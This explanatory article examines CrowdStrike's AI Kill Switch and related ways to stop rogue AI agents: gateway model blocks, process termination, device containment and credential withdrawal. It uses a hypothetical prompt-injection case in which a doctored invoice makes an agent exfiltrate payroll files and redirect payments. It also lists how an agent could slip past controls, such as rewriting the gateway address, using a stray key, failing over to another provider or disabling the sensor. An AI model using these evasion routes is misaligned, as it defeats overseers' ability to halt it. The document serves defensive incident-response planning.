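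It also matters what the detector counts. A prompt filter checks individual requests, and the invoice job could involve 300 of them. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of requests, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a perfectly honest session would be

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

Nearly every long session would set off the filter. Its mistakes tend to cluster, so the true share of sessions would be lower, but a filter for agents needs a far smaller error rate per request than one for short chats.

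Checking 101 alerts at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, a full day's work for two people. Using the switch on every alert without checking would interrupt about a hundred legitimate jobs for each rogue one. Because the switch was so coarse in late November, each of those mistakes would have cut off other agents too. Someone who has cleared 300 false alarms since Monday will be tempted to assume the next alert is also false. That assumption is correct 99% of the time, but when it is wrong, a rogue agent keeps working until somebody treats the alert as real.

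CrowdStrike says agents already trigger 2.5 times as many "detection leads" (signals that may deserve investigation) as humans do. To sell its managed service, it presents the figure as a sign of how much risk agents bring. But agents could also trigger more leads because they are more active than people, or because software built to monitor people flags agents' behavior as unusual.

Combining detectors is probably the most promising way to reduce false alarms. If the company raised an alert only when two detectors agreed, each as good as the one above and each making unrelated mistakes, it would get about one false alarm a day and still catch 98% of rogue sessions. In practice the mistakes are related. For example, a legitimate year-end job that opens thousands of files and sends them to the auditors can trigger both a rule and a baseline detector. This is a strong argument for Guardian's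 joined-up record, because the employee's prompt ("send the year-end files to the auditors") is the one piece of evidence that would clear the job quickly.

CrowdStrike's other remedy is to have AI check the alerts. Its investigating agents collect the evidence on an alert, reach a verdict and prepare a response, and CrowdStrike says an analyst then makes the decision. Digitalisation World's *CrowdStrike delivers Charlotte AI Detection Triage* reports that an older, related feature, which sorts ordinary security alerts, is over 98% accurate and saves more than 40 hours of work a week. If that tool were right 98% of the time about both real and false alerts, it would reduce the day's 101 alerts to about three, almost certainly including the real one.

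High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that a tool will keep the alerts about real incidents. If 100 of 101 alerts are false, a tool that dismissed them all would be 99% accurate but would also dismiss the only real one. Before letting software filter alerts, a customer should ask CrowdStrike what share of real incidents the software dismisses.

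## Cutting off an agent's access to its AI model

After an analyst decides that an alert is real, an administrator can use the switch, which customers got on 3 November, to make an AI gateway refuse requests to a model. An agent depends on its model for every new action, so it should stop acting within one round of its loop.

CrowdStrike's product page for Guardian, *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate*, only outlines how this works. Much of the detail has to be inferred from how AI gateways generally work, and CrowdStrike's gateway may differ in places.

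### What happens to a blocked request

An administrator can block an agent's model requests only if the agent sends them through a gateway. Most harnesses have a setting for the address that receives these requests. This is normally the model provider's address, and the IT department replaces it with the gateway's. The gateway usually stores the company's real key to the provider and issues substitute keys that work only at the gateway.

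A block then takes five steps:

1. The harness sends its next request to the gateway. Besides the conversation and the list of tools, the request contains the name of a model and a key. CrowdStrike has documented the gateway's position. SiliconANGLE reported in September that it would sit in front of a company's AI traffic and apply CrowdStrike's policies to every call.
2. The gateway identifies the caller. In September CrowdStrike promised that policy decisions would take account of the user, the agent, the endpoint and its security posture, but did not explain how the gateway would learn which agent was calling. The key is probably the main clue.
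3. The gateway checks whether a block applies. CrowdStrike has documented who can set one: in the press release that Slashdot quotes, an authorised administrator triggers the action and an audit trail records it. It is an inference that the block takes the form of a rule, which the gateway checks on each request.
4. The gateway refuses the request. It sends the harness an error and sends the provider nothing. CrowdStrike documents the refusal, but the product page doesn't specify the error.
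5. The harness gets no action back, so it has nothing new to run. This is an inference from the agent's loop.

The choice of error in step 4 affects what the agent does next. Software that calls AI models usually treats "forbidden" as final and "too many requests" as temporary. After a "forbidden" error, the harness will probably show the employee a message and stop. After "too many requests", it will wait and try again. It may retry only twice, or all night if an engineer set it up for long unattended jobs. An agent that keeps retrying gets no new actions during the block, but it will resume work automatically once someone lifts it.

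The agent may also take more actions before it halts. Models can return several actions in one reply, so if the last reply before the block contained ten file moves, the harness can carry out all ten before it needs the model again. If the model is halfway through a reply when the administrator acts, the gateway might cut the reply off, or it might let the reply finish and give the agent one more batch of actions.

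Failover is a more serious problem. Many gateways can send a request to a second provider when the first one fails, so that one supplier's outage doesn't take down a company's software. Some harnesses do the same with a list of backup models. If an administrator blocks only the first provider, an agent set up this way could be working again a second later on another provider's model. A well-designed gateway would treat a deliberate block differently from an outage, but customers should check that theirs does. If it doesn't, they have to block every model on the agent's backup list, which also cuts off every other agent that uses one of those models.

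### What the block leaves in place

CrowdStrike told Subin that the switch doesn't delete the agent's code. The program stays installed on the laptop, and its process stays open with the conversation in memory. The employee's login also still works unless someone has revoked it.

Commands that the harness has already started keep running, because the operating system runs them and they don't need the model. Scheduled jobs also keep running if they don't need the model. For example, if the agent scheduled an ordinary script to copy new invoices to another folder every midnight, the script will still run. If the scheduled job instead starts the agent and asks it to do the copying, the agent will open, send its first request to the model and get an error.

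Some agents start helper agents to do parts of a job. Each helper runs its own loop and needs its own access to a model. Blocking one provider stops the helpers that reach it through the gateway, but a helper that uses a different provider can still finish its part, even though the agent that started it can no longer use the result.

The block won't affect other companies that use the same provider, or agents in the same company that reach the provider by another route.

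### A file transfer that outlasts the block

Suppose the doctored invoice is in a small folder, so the agent reaches it early. The first model call returns a command to list the folder, and the second returns a command to open the invoice. On the third call, the harness sends the hidden instruction to the model, which returns a command to pack the payroll folder into a 6-gigabyte archive. The fourth call returns a command to upload the archive to the attacker's address. The harness starts the upload at 10:00.

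The office connection can send 100 megabits a second, which is 12.5 megabytes. The upload therefore takes

$$\frac{6{,}000 \text{ MB}}{12.5 \text{ MB/s}} = 480 \text{ seconds},$$

or eight minutes.

At 10:02 an administrator sees an alert about the unfamiliar address and blocks the model provider. By then the laptop has uploaded 1.5 gigabytes. The upload continues because it is an ordinary connection from the laptop to an outside server and doesn't pass through the gateway. The harness makes no model calls while it waits for the upload, so the gateway has nothing to refuse. When the upload finishes at 10:08, the harness makes its fifth model call, to send the model the result, and the gateway refuses it.

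The administrator acted six minutes before the upload finished, but the attacker still got all 6 gigabytes. If the harness had run the upload in the background and kept calling the model to check on it, the refusal would have come sooner, but the upload would have continued. To keep the remaining 4.5 gigabytes from the attacker, somebody would have had to end the upload program or cut the laptop's connection.

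The block did prevent a fifth reply, which might have contained a command to delete the archive and the record of recent commands, or to start on the folder of employment contracts. How much harm a block prevents depends on how the agent works. It stops almost all the remaining work of an agent that makes a separate model call for each file it moves, but it may prevent nothing important if the agent has just started one long command.

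### CrowdStrike's gateway and other companies' gateways

Futurum Group's *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution* reports that CrowdStrike planned to deliver its Falcon AI Gateway first as an online service. Customers would not have to install a gateway server, and their requests would presumably go through CrowdStrike's servers. An outage there could cut off every agent that depends on the gateway, even if nobody had used the kill switch.

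In September, Futurum Group also listed model access controls on Guardian's roadmap, so this part of the product was very new when the switch launched. It might work well, but customers had little experience with it by the end of November.

The gateway covers MCP traffic as well as what CrowdStrike's September announcement calls "supported" AI models and services. This could help in an emergency, because the gateway could refuse any tool calls it carries for an agent as well as the agent's model requests. However, the product page's definition of the switch mentions only models and providers.

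CrowdStrike doesn't charge extra for the gateway, which makes sense for the company because the switch is useless to customers without a gateway. The announcement didn't give a price for Guardian itself, according to EconoTimes.

Many large companies already have one from somebody else. In June, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that AIDR, Guardian's predecessor, would work with gateways from eight partners:

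- Databricks
- Google Cloud
- JetStream Security
- Kong
- LiteLLM
- Maxim AI
- Microsoft Azure
- TrueFoundry

Through these integrations, CrowdStrike's software could inspect prompts and apply a customer's policies without the customer having to rebuild its systems. Maxim AI's chief executive, Vaibhavi Gangwar, said customers of its Bifrost gateway could check prompts before they reached a model and automatically block or rewrite risky replies. CrowdStrike (2026) similarly described its September integration with Google Agent Gateway as protection against problems such as prompt injection and data leaks.

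CrowdStrike didn't mention a kill switch in the June announcement, more than four months before the launch. EconoTimes doesn't name the third-party gateways the switch can use. The technical step from a filter to a switch is probably small. If CrowdStrike's software can have a partner's gateway block one dangerous prompt, it could presumably have the gateway block every prompt to a particular model. But someone would still have to build and test that feature for each gateway, so some of the eight partners may not support the switch.

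A customer could test how quickly the block takes effect with a harmless agent. They would have it count files in an empty folder, block its model, and measure the time from the administrator's click to the first refused request. The test would also show which error the harness receives and whether failover gets around the block.

Customers who use a partner's gateway should also ask what it does when it can't reach CrowdStrike. Some gateways send each request to an outside security service for a verdict. If the service doesn't respond, the gateway can let the request through (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Most companies would ordinarily prefer to fail open, because otherwise a fault at the security service stops everyone's work. But if the kill switch relies on the same verdicts, a gateway that fails open could let a blocked agent reach its model again during an outage.

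### When an agent has more than one route

The switch works fully only if all of an agent's model traffic passes through a gateway where the block applies. An agent might bypass the gateway entirely or for only part of its traffic. For example, a coding agent might send its main requests through the company's gateway while an extension calls a cheaper model directly to summarise long files. If the cheaper model can also propose actions, the agent may be able to continue, though less capably.

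A company may also have several gateways, which makes the switch harder to use. If an agent can reach the same model through two gateways, the company has to block the agent at both. Bernard said in CrowdStrike's June announcement that every enterprise runs AI across multiple gateways, models and interfaces, and argued for managing them all from CrowdStrike's platform.

An agent that can run commands might bypass the gateway. The gateway's address is often a line in a settings file on the laptop, and an agent trying to get around an error could edit that line to point to the provider. It would then need a key that the provider accepts, which is a good reason to keep the real key at the gateway, where the agent can't read it. This precaution fails if a developer has left a personal key in another file on the same laptop.

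In the same June announcement, JetStream's chief executive, Raj Rajamani, said, "You can't secure AI with gateways alone." He also has a product to sell, but his company is one of the gateway partners, so he wasn't simply criticizing a competitor's technology.

### Telling one agent from another

To stop one agent without affecting the others, the gateway has to identify that agent's requests. This is difficult because the gateway receives only text and a key. If forty agents share a key, their requests can look much the same, and blocking the key stops all forty.

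Agents often share a key because it's convenient. A team gets one key for a project, puts it in a settings file, and copies the file each time somebody builds another agent. Sharing an account with a provider causes the same problem. If two departments use one account and the administrator suspends it, both lose their agents.

There are better ways to identify an agent, and each has a weakness:

- The company can issue a separate key to each agent. This is simple and works with most gateways, but an agent that can read files may find another agent's key on the same machine and use it.
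- The harness can put the agent's name in each request. Anyone who controls the harness can change the name, so this helps with honest agents and does little against an attacker.
- The gateway can use the network address the request came from. Several agents may run on one server, and a whole office can share one address on the internet.
- On a managed laptop, CrowdStrike could match the request with the Falcon sensor's record of which process opened the connection. This would be hard to fake, and few gateway companies have anything like it. It wouldn't work on a device without the sensor.

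CrowdStrike's September promise to use context about the agent and the endpoint suggests that it has the last method in mind. Agentic IdP could also help, because it gives agents cryptographically verifiable identities, according to CrowdStrike's *AI Detection and Response*. An agent with such an identity couldn't pass for another one by changing a name. CrowdStrike lists Agentic IdP next to the switch on the page but doesn't claim that the switch uses it.

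For now, the switch acts on models and providers, so it doesn't need to tell agents apart. Suppose 400 agents use a company's gateway, 250 of them depend on the same provider, and one of those 250 has gone wrong. Blocking the provider stops the rogue agent and 249 others, some of which will be halfway through a job. If one of them answers customers' questions on the company's website, customers will notice before most of the staff do. The security team could also lose its own AI tools during the investigation if they use the same provider through the gateway.

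Blocking by agent type, which CrowdStrike lists as "coming soon", would reduce the number of other agents cut off to 59. That is a big improvement, but a team still couldn't stop one person's copy of the coding agent without blocking it for everyone else who uses it.

A company can make the November switch more precise by giving its riskiest agent a model that nothing else uses, so that blocking the model stops only that agent. This takes planning and is practical for perhaps a handful of agents. It also assumes the company knows in advance which agents will cause trouble.

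JetStream Security's *JetStream Releases 'AI Kill Switch' to Shut Down Individual Agents* describes a product with finer control, which stops one agent within seconds by revoking that agent's own permissions while the others keep running. The company demonstrated it at a security conference in Las Vegas in early August. To decide what to revoke, the product uses records of who started the action, which agent is carrying it out, what that agent is supposed to do and which employee is responsible for it. The customer has to map all of this before an emergency. An agent that nobody has mapped, or one that uses a colleague's login, would presumably be much harder to stop individually. JetStream's description is marketing, like CrowdStrike's, but it shows that a gateway partner considered single-agent control feasible three months before CrowdStrike launched its switch. CrowdStrike's venture fund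 is an investor in JetStream.

A coarse block on the whole provider stops an agent that has stolen another agent's key, when blocking its original key would not. It also helps when a large group of agents goes wrong together. Shipley told SiliconANGLE that between 1,000 and 1,400 agents swarmed to the problem in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A team facing that many agents inside its own systems wouldn't want to identify them one at a time before cutting them off.

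### Restoring access

According to Subin, a person has to decide both to cut off access and to restore it. To restore it, an administrator probably just removes the block, and the gateway forwards the next request to the provider as usual.

What the agent does next depends on the harness. If the harness has been retrying, the agent resumes without anyone touching the laptop. If it stopped with an error message, the employee may type "continue" or start a new job.

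Letting the agent continue after a hijacking is dangerous because its conversation still contains the text of the doctored invoice. The model receives the hidden instruction again and may return the same upload command. Deleting the invoice from the folder doesn't remove the text from the conversation, and restarting the program may not either, because many harnesses save conversations to disk. The security team should discard both the conversation and the invoice before it lifts the block. It should also look for scheduled jobs the agent created and replace any keys the agent could have read.

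If several agents share one of those keys, replacing it keeps each agent cut off until somebody gives it the new key, even after the administrator has lifted the block.

Whatever led an agent to do something it shouldn't may still be there afterward. An agent that deleted backups because the server was full may well do it again unless somebody frees up space or removes its permission to delete.

Even an honest agent can make mistakes when it resumes, because its conversation doesn't include anything that happened after the block. Suppose an agent sent a payment to a supplier, and the block arrived before the harness could return the confirmation to the model. If an employee restarts the job from the beginning, the agent may pay the supplier twice. Some payment systems prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference and rejecting duplicates, but not all do. The sorting job carries less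 risk. If the employee has moved the remaining invoices by hand, the agent will fail to find them and report a problem.

All of this is harder to manage because lifting the November switch's block on a provider restores all 250 agents, including the one that caused the incident. To lift the block safely, the team first has to stop the rogue agent some other way. On a managed laptop, it could isolate the device or use Guardian's list of permitted agents to bar that type of agent. The other 249 agents stay idle in the meantime. A team that has cut off several providers can at least restore them one at a time, starting with those the rogue agent never used.

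## Ending the agent's process, blocking its restart and cutting its network access

The payroll upload ran for six minutes after the administrator blocked the agent's model. Ending the upload program on the laptop at 10:02 instead would have kept 4.5 of the 6 gigabytes from the attacker. CrowdStrike advertised this kind of stop when it launched the switch, but accounts of the launch disagree about whether customers could use it.

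### What had shipped by early December

The wordings are hard to reconcile:

- According to the press release that Slashdot quotes, a defender can end a rogue agent "where it runs", keep it from relaunching and remove its access to the company's network.
- On its page of autumn releases, CrowdStrike says the switch uses the Falcon sensor to end malicious agents and stop them "from executing again across the organization".
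- On launch day, EconoTimes reported that CrowdStrike "plans endpoint termination soon but has not given a date".

Much of the press followed CrowdStrike's version. *Ügynök-likvidátort rakott a Falcon Guardianbe a CrowdStrike* (2026), from the Hungarian technology news site HWSW, presents all three actions as available to customers that week. *CrowdStrike представила інструмент AI Kill Switch для блокування автономних AI-агентів* (2026), from the Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, is more careful. It says that activating the switch sends an order to the gateways, and separately that CrowdStrike is "rolling out" process termination, relaunch blocking and network cuts across the Falcon platform. That wording leaves unclear whether the rollout is complete.

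EconoTimes is probably right. A reporter has little reason to falsely say that a date is missing, and CrowdStrike itself claimed only that the switch controls model access, both in its launch summary and on its late-November product page. CrowdStrike may have added termination since then, but its release page gives no date for it and includes a warning about unreleased features. Customers can check the detailed release notes, which require a login.

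Daniel Bernard added to the confusion by telling Subin that CrowdStrike has the access to kill a process "at the root". "Root" can mean the first process in a chain or the most privileged level of a computer. He was right about the access, since the Falcon sensor runs with very high privileges, but the November switch didn't use that access.

Customers could still end an agent's process without the switch, using Falcon's long-standing general-purpose tools for responding to break-ins. One of them, Real Time Response, lets an authorised analyst open a remote command session on a device, list the running programs and end one. Analysts can also ban a program by its digital fingerprint, or contain a device by cutting nearly all its network connections. CrowdStrike built these tools for malware, but they work on an agent because its harness is an ordinary program. This may be why CrowdStrike says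 in its press release that a defender "can" do all three.

A finished switch would find the right processes for the analyst and act on many devices at once. If 200 laptops were running the same hijacked agent and stopping it took three minutes on each, one analyst would need ten hours to do it by hand. A script would be much faster, but analysts would rather not have to write one during an attack.

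### Ending a process and everything it started

When the harness runs a command, the operating system starts a new process for it, and that process can start others. In the payroll example, the harness started a command shell, and the shell started the upload program. Each process is the parent of the ones it starts, and together they form a process tree.

On Windows, macOS and Linux, a child process normally keeps running after its parent ends. An analyst who ended only the harness at 10:02 could therefore lose the same 6 gigabytes as the administrator who blocked the model. The analyst also has to end the upload program, which uploads another 750 megabytes for every minute it takes to find.

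It is better to end the harness before stopping the upload. Otherwise the harness reports the failed command to the model, which may return another command that uploads the archive a different way.

The analyst can also choose between asking a program to close and ending it by force. A program can ignore a request to close or delay closing, perhaps to save its files first, but it can't prevent a forced end. Force is therefore safer against a rogue agent, though an agent stopped halfway through writing a spreadsheet may leave a damaged file.

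All of this applies to malware too. Agents are harder to stop completely because their ordinary work spreads into places outside the process tree:

- Some coding agents run as extensions inside a code editor and share a process with other extensions. Ending that process stops all of them.
- An agent can ask a container service that is already running to start a container. The operating system records the service as the parent, so the container isn't in the agent's tree. On Windows and macOS the container usually runs inside a virtual machine, which can look like a single program from outside.
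- A child process can detach itself, after which the operating system no longer records who started it. The sensor's log of process launches may still contain the link, which gives CrowdStrike an advantage over the task manager that comes with the computer.
- An agent can log in to a server and start a long job there, or submit the job to a cloud service. The laptop then has no process for the analyst to end.

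An agent can have a shell and a container running on a laptop and a job running on a cloud server. Stopping one can leave the others running, and the analyst may not know about the cloud job. Bernard told Subin that the decision is "very binary", because you either kill the agent or you don't, but this is true only of a single process.

Claude Cowork does its work in a virtual machine. CrowdStrike says on its release page that Guardian secures "virtualized agents", but doesn't explain whether Guardian will be able to end a process inside the virtual machine or only the whole virtual machine, which would also stop anything else running there.

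Termination also depends on the sensor working. Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik said, in comments reproduced on Slashdot, that a kill switch's effectiveness depends partly on whether the agent or the security infrastructure has been compromised. An agent with administrator rights could try to disable the sensor before anyone uses the kill switch. Security companies build in protection against tampering, which makes this difficult. The gateway block still has an advantage because the gateway normally runs on a computer the agent doesn't control.

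### Keeping the program from starting again

A stopped agent can be running again within seconds. Operating systems can automatically restart background programs that stop, and an employee who notices that her agent has closed will probably reopen it. So the security team should set the launch block before it ends the process.

Security software has to recognise a program to stop it from launching. Blocking a file name is easy, but anyone can easily get around the block by renaming the file. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, stays the same when the file is renamed but changes with every update. Popular coding agents update so often that a banned hash could be out of date within days. Companies usually sign their programs digitally, and a block on the signature keeps working after updates, but it may also block the same company's other programs.

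Agents written as scripts are harder to block. The operating system launches a general interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, and the interpreter reads the agent's code. Blocking Python on a developer's laptop would stop the agent, but also much of the developer's other work. The security software has to check which script the interpreter is opening, but a developer (or the agent) can copy that script to a new file. CrowdStrike hasn't said in its announcements which of these methods Guardian uses.

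The promise to stop an agent from running again "across the organization" also leaves open what counts as the same agent. Suppose 60 employees use the product that sorted the invoices, and only one copy has read the doctored invoice. Banning the product on every device would also stop the 59 copies that haven't read it. If the attacker sent the invoice to the whole finance department, banning all 60 makes sense. The person using the switch may have to decide before knowing how many copies are affected.

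### Guardian's list of permitted agents

Компьютерное Обозрение reports that the kill switch will use Guardian's policies to keep an agent from restarting. This probably relies on Agent Access Controls, the list of permitted agents from September, which customers already had.

The list allows or blocks programs regardless of what they are doing. If the invoice agent is on the list, Guardian lets it run both before and after it reads the doctored invoice. The list is good at keeping out agents that employees download without asking. But a kill switch is meant to stop an approved agent that goes wrong in the middle of a job, and the list doesn't do that.

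An administrator could take the agent off the list during the incident, but the effect depends on when Guardian checks the list. If it checks programs that are already running, removing the agent would stop it mid-task on every managed device, and customers would have had a crude kill switch since September. If it checks only when a program launches, the agent would keep working until something closed it.

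The published descriptions leave unclear whether Guardian stops agents that are already running or only blocks them at launch. SiliconANGLE wrote that it "shuts down" agents the security team hasn't approved, while CrowdStrike wrote in its September blog post that it prevents unauthorised types "from running". AJ Shipley admitted that same week that CrowdStrike had no kill switch, which suggests that Guardian checks at launch. A customer could find out in a few minutes by removing a harmless agent from the approved list while the agent is counting files and seeing whether it stops.

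CrowdStrike also promised in the September post that Guardian would contain incidents by blocking "malicious agent behaviors", which is narrower than stopping an agent. Guardian might block the upload command but leave the harness running, and the harness would then prompt the model for the next step. If the agent made a mistake, this is often the best response, because the agent can continue with the invoices. But a hijacked agent still has the attacker's instruction in its conversation and may try again.

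### Cutting the network connection

Containing a device cuts its network connections but leaves its programs running. The Falcon sensor blocks the connections on the device itself, so containment works on an employee's home network as well as in the office. The sensor keeps a connection to CrowdStrike open so the security team can investigate the device and eventually release it. Administrators can also permit connections to a few other addresses.

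In the payroll example, containment at 10:02 would have stopped the upload at about 1.5 gigabytes without anyone having to find the upload program. Unless the administrator had permitted the gateway's address, containment would also have stopped the agent from reaching its model, so the harness would have received no new actions.

Network containment doesn't stop commands that need no network. For example, a script the agent had started to delete every file on the laptop's disk would keep running. An agent whose model runs on the device could also keep choosing new actions. Containment also doesn't stop a job the agent has already started on a cloud server.

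This also cuts the employee off from her email, video calls and the shared folder. Containing a server can affect far more people. Компьютерное Обозрение warns that isolating an agent that runs automated payments or logistics could halt a whole company's operations.

Cutting off only the agent would be much less disruptive, and CrowdStrike appears to promise this in its press release, which refers to ending "its" (the agent's) network access. The security software would have to recognise connections from the agent's child processes as well as from the harness, because one of those processes, the upload program, is sending the payroll files. The agent's connections are harder to identify when they go through a program the employee also uses. If the agent controls her web browser, its traffic and hers leave from the same process.

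The press release refers to "enterprise" network access. If CrowdStrike means only access to the company's own systems, the agent could still send the archive, which is already on the laptop, to an address on the public internet. Full containment of the device would stop that. Before customers rely on the narrower control, CrowdStrike should specify whether it also blocks access to the public internet.

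Containment cuts off both agents and human users, so it doesn't have to tell them apart. This is crude but hard for an agent to get around. It also avoids an objection in Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Redefines Cybersecurity Architecture for Autonomous AI* (2026), that traditional network controls are obsolete because agents behave so much like human users.

### Withdrawing the agent's credentials

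Someone can stop the job on the cloud server by revoking the credential it uses. This can work even if no analyst can find the process sending requests to the company's database, because the database can reject those requests.

CrowdStrike's Agentic Identity Provider (Agentic IdP) gives each agent its own identity and temporary access. An identity provider confirms who is asking for access and issues proof that other systems accept. Villamil (2026), in *Blast radius shrinks with CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian*, reports that an agent using Agentic IdP can never have more privilege than the person who started the agent.

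CrowdStrike describes the credentials as short-lived and "tightly scoped", meaning that each permits only a few actions. For the invoice job, Agentic IdP might issue a credential that lets the agent read and move files in the invoice folder for 15 minutes. The harness sends this credential to the file server with each request. If the job takes longer, the harness requests a new one, and Agentic IdP can check the agent's current risk before issuing it.

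In this example, a narrowly scoped credential would probably have done more good than any kill switch. The employee is allowed to open the payroll folder, so limiting the agent to her privileges wouldn't have protected the folder, but a credential for only the invoice folder would have. It is difficult to decide what a task needs before the agent starts. If the credential is too narrow, employees will complain that the agent keeps failing, and somebody will widen it.

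A short lifetime limits the damage if nobody can cancel a credential directly. Some systems accept a credential until it expires and don't check with the service that issued it. If a credential lasts 15 minutes and the administrator blocks renewal at a random moment, the agent keeps its access for another 7.5 minutes on average and 15 at most. With a traditional access key that never expires, the agent keeps its access until somebody cancels the key.

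Shipley told Villamil's colleagues that giving each agent its own identifier would keep a swarm of agents from working together on systems they shouldn't reach. It would also let an administrator withdraw one agent's access without affecting the rest, which is impossible if they all share an employee's login.

Withdrawing a credential doesn't stop everything. The attacker's server doesn't require a company credential, so once the archive is on the laptop, the upload can proceed. Some systems check a credential only when a connection opens, so connections that are already open keep working. An agent with enough privilege may also have created a second access key for itself, which may still work after the original credential is cancelled.

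CrowdStrike lists Agentic IdP among its September releases. According to its autumn page, the product works with the AI gateway to govern which company resources each agent can reach. Controlling that access is central to at least one rival product. Axios reported in September that Salesforce's MuleSoft had developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that targets the resources agents need.

### How the actions compare

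The table assumes that each action works as intended on an agent running on a managed laptop. The last column shows the status as of early December 2026.

| Action | What it halts | What can survive | What else it disrupts | Available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block model access | New actions from the blocked model | Running commands and the harness itself | Other agents that use the same model or provider | Yes, as the AI Kill Switch |
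| End the process and its children | The harness and its commands on that device | Containers, scheduled jobs and remote jobs | Unsaved work, and other extensions in the same program | By hand with older Falcon tools; planned for the switch, no date |
| Refuse a relaunch | Later starts on managed devices | Possibly the copy already running | Everyone who uses that type of agent | Yes for supported types, through the permitted list |
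| Contain the device | Uploads and other connections from the device | Local commands and remote jobs | Nearly all the employee's online work | Yes, as an older Falcon function |
| Cut off only the agent's network access | The agent's own connections | Local commands, and traffic through shared programs | Little, if the software identifies the connections correctly | Advertised; no date |
| Withdraw the agent's credential | Requests to systems that check it | Local work, open connections and any second key | Anyone who shares the credential | Through Agentic IdP, if the company uses it |

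The best response to the payroll upload in December would have been to contain the laptop. Containment affects more than the agent, but it would have stopped the transfer immediately and given the security team time to find the processes. If an agent is deleting local files, it would be better to end the process tree first, because containment wouldn't stop the deletions.

### Coordinating the stops

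Stopping an agent that works in several places takes several of these actions, so CrowdStrike plans to coordinate containment beyond the device. According to Компьютерное Обозрение, Falcon Next-Gen Identity Security would withdraw access rights in real time, Falcon Shield would handle containment in online business software, and the Falcon Seraphic Enterprise Browser would end sessions in web applications.

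Some of these products already exist. CrowdStrike's autumn page, for example, lists the Seraphic browser as available. But no single command yet makes them act together on one agent.

That command would need data showing which records refer to the same agent. The invoice agent might appear as process 4127 on a laptop, a key at the gateway, an account in Salesforce and a session in a browser. Компьютерное Обозрение says Agent Graph, Guardian's record linking a user's prompt to the actions that followed, supplies this data. If a link is missing from the graph, the switch could stop the laptop process but leave the Salesforce account active, and a wrong link could cause it to disable a colleague's agent.

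The order of these steps also matters. CrowdStrike argues that agents look for another path when they meet an obstacle, so an agent that loses its Salesforce account but still has a model may try the browser session next. Blocking the model first prevents this because the agent can no longer choose a new approach. The team can then deal with the commands that are still running. This is a good reason to have built the gateway block first, but when data is already leaving the laptop, CrowdStrike would need to follow it quickly with the other steps.

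Each added system is another thing that can fail. Suppose a coordinated stop has to work in five places and succeeds in each 98% of the time, with unrelated failures. The chance that all five work is

$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90,$$

so about one incident in ten would leave the agent with access somewhere. The percentages are invented, but even a reliable system needs to show the analyst which stops succeeded. A console that displayed only "agent terminated" would be dangerous in that tenth case, because the analyst would have no reason to look for the part that was still running.

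## What has already happened when the agent stops

Even a stop that works everywhere doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Gartner's Apeksha Kaushik told CSO Online, in comments that Slashdot reproduces, that people should see a kill switch as an emergency brake and not a "rewind button". She said it may prevent further actions but might not reverse earlier ones. The agent may already have read data, changed systems, sent messages and started payments.

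Suppose an accounts department uses an agent that can look up suppliers, edit their records, send email and start payments. At 10:00 it opens an invoice with a hidden instruction to redirect suppliers' money to an attacker's bank account. At 10:10 an administrator blocks the agent's model. By then the agent has taken 150 actions. In order, it has read 90 supplier records, changed the bank details in 40 of them, emailed 12 suppliers to say their money will be a week late, and started 8 payments.

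### What the company can take back

The bank details are the easiest to fix if the accounting system keeps the old values. A bank can often cancel a payment it hasn't processed yet, but an instant transfer may reach the attacker within seconds. After that, the company needs the receiving bank's help to recover the money, which may already be gone.

The company can't unsend the 12 emails. It can only send a correction, which has the side benefit of warning the suppliers.

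Reading the 90 records may have done little harm if the agent didn't pass them on. The harness sent them to the model, so copies exist in the conversation and possibly in the provider's logs. If the agent also sent them to the attacker, the company can't get them back. It can change a stolen password so it no longer works, but it can't make leaked salaries from the payroll archive useless to the attacker.

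The changed records can keep causing damage after the agent has stopped. Suppose the accounting software pays all outstanding bills at 18:00 every day, without using the agent or a model. If nobody has corrected the 40 records by then, it will send the attacker whatever the company owes those suppliers. The administrator stopped the agent in ten minutes, but the company has less than eight hours to prevent what could be the largest loss of the day.

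### Counting the actions before the stop

Kaushik named three conditions for a kill switch to be effective, and the first is how quickly someone detects the abnormal behaviour. Detection is only part of the delay. A person then has to decide what to do, and the stop has to take effect. If the agent works at a steady pace, the number of actions before the stop is

$$N = \frac{t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{enforcement}}}{t_{\text{action}}}.$$

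In the example, the alert arrives after 360 seconds, the administrator takes 220 seconds to read it and decide, and the block takes effect 20 seconds later. The agent takes one action every 4 seconds, so

$$N = \frac{360 + 220 + 20}{4} = 150.$$

These figures are invented, but changing one at a time gives an idea of which delays matter:

| Change | Total delay (seconds) | Seconds per action | Actions before the stop |
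|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 4 | 150 |
| Detection takes 180 seconds | 420 | 4 | 105 |
| Decision takes 20 seconds | 400 | 4 | 100 |
| Enforcement is instant | 580 | 4 | 145 |
| Enforcement takes 20 minutes | 1,780 | 4 | 445 |
| Decision takes 8 hours | 29,180 | 4 | 7,295 |
| The agent works four times as fast | 600 | 1 | 600 |

Halving the detection time prevents 45 actions, including every email and payment, but the agent would already have read its 90 records and changed 15 of them. An instant block prevents only 5 actions, though in this case all 5 are payments.

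CrowdStrike advertises the switch as "quick control" over model access. The benefit of that speed depends on what the company would have done otherwise. Without a switch, the administrator might spend 20 minutes finding out which team owns the agent and who can log in to the provider's account. Blocking access in 20 seconds instead prevents 295 actions. But once enforcement takes 20 seconds, nearly all the remaining delay comes from detecting the problem and deciding to use the switch, so a faster switch wouldn't help much.

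The eight-hour row applies if the alert arrives at midnight and nobody looks at it until morning. When Straiker released its own kill switch in August, its chief executive, Ankur Shah, told SecurityBrief US that "'open a ticket' is not an incident response plan" for software that works outside business hours. Shah has a product to sell, but he is right about the problem. A company could hire staff for the night shift, or let software trigger the stop and accept more mistaken stops.

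The formula counts actions, which is a poor measure of harm. In the payroll example, the upload was the agent's fourth action. At 4 seconds per action, it would have started about 12 seconds after the agent began work, and no security team will notice, decide and act that quickly. A single action can also be a script that changes 10,000 records. For actions this damaging, the company needs a safeguard that applies beforehand, such as a bank rule that a second person must approve any payment to new account details before it is released.

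### Coverage and compromise

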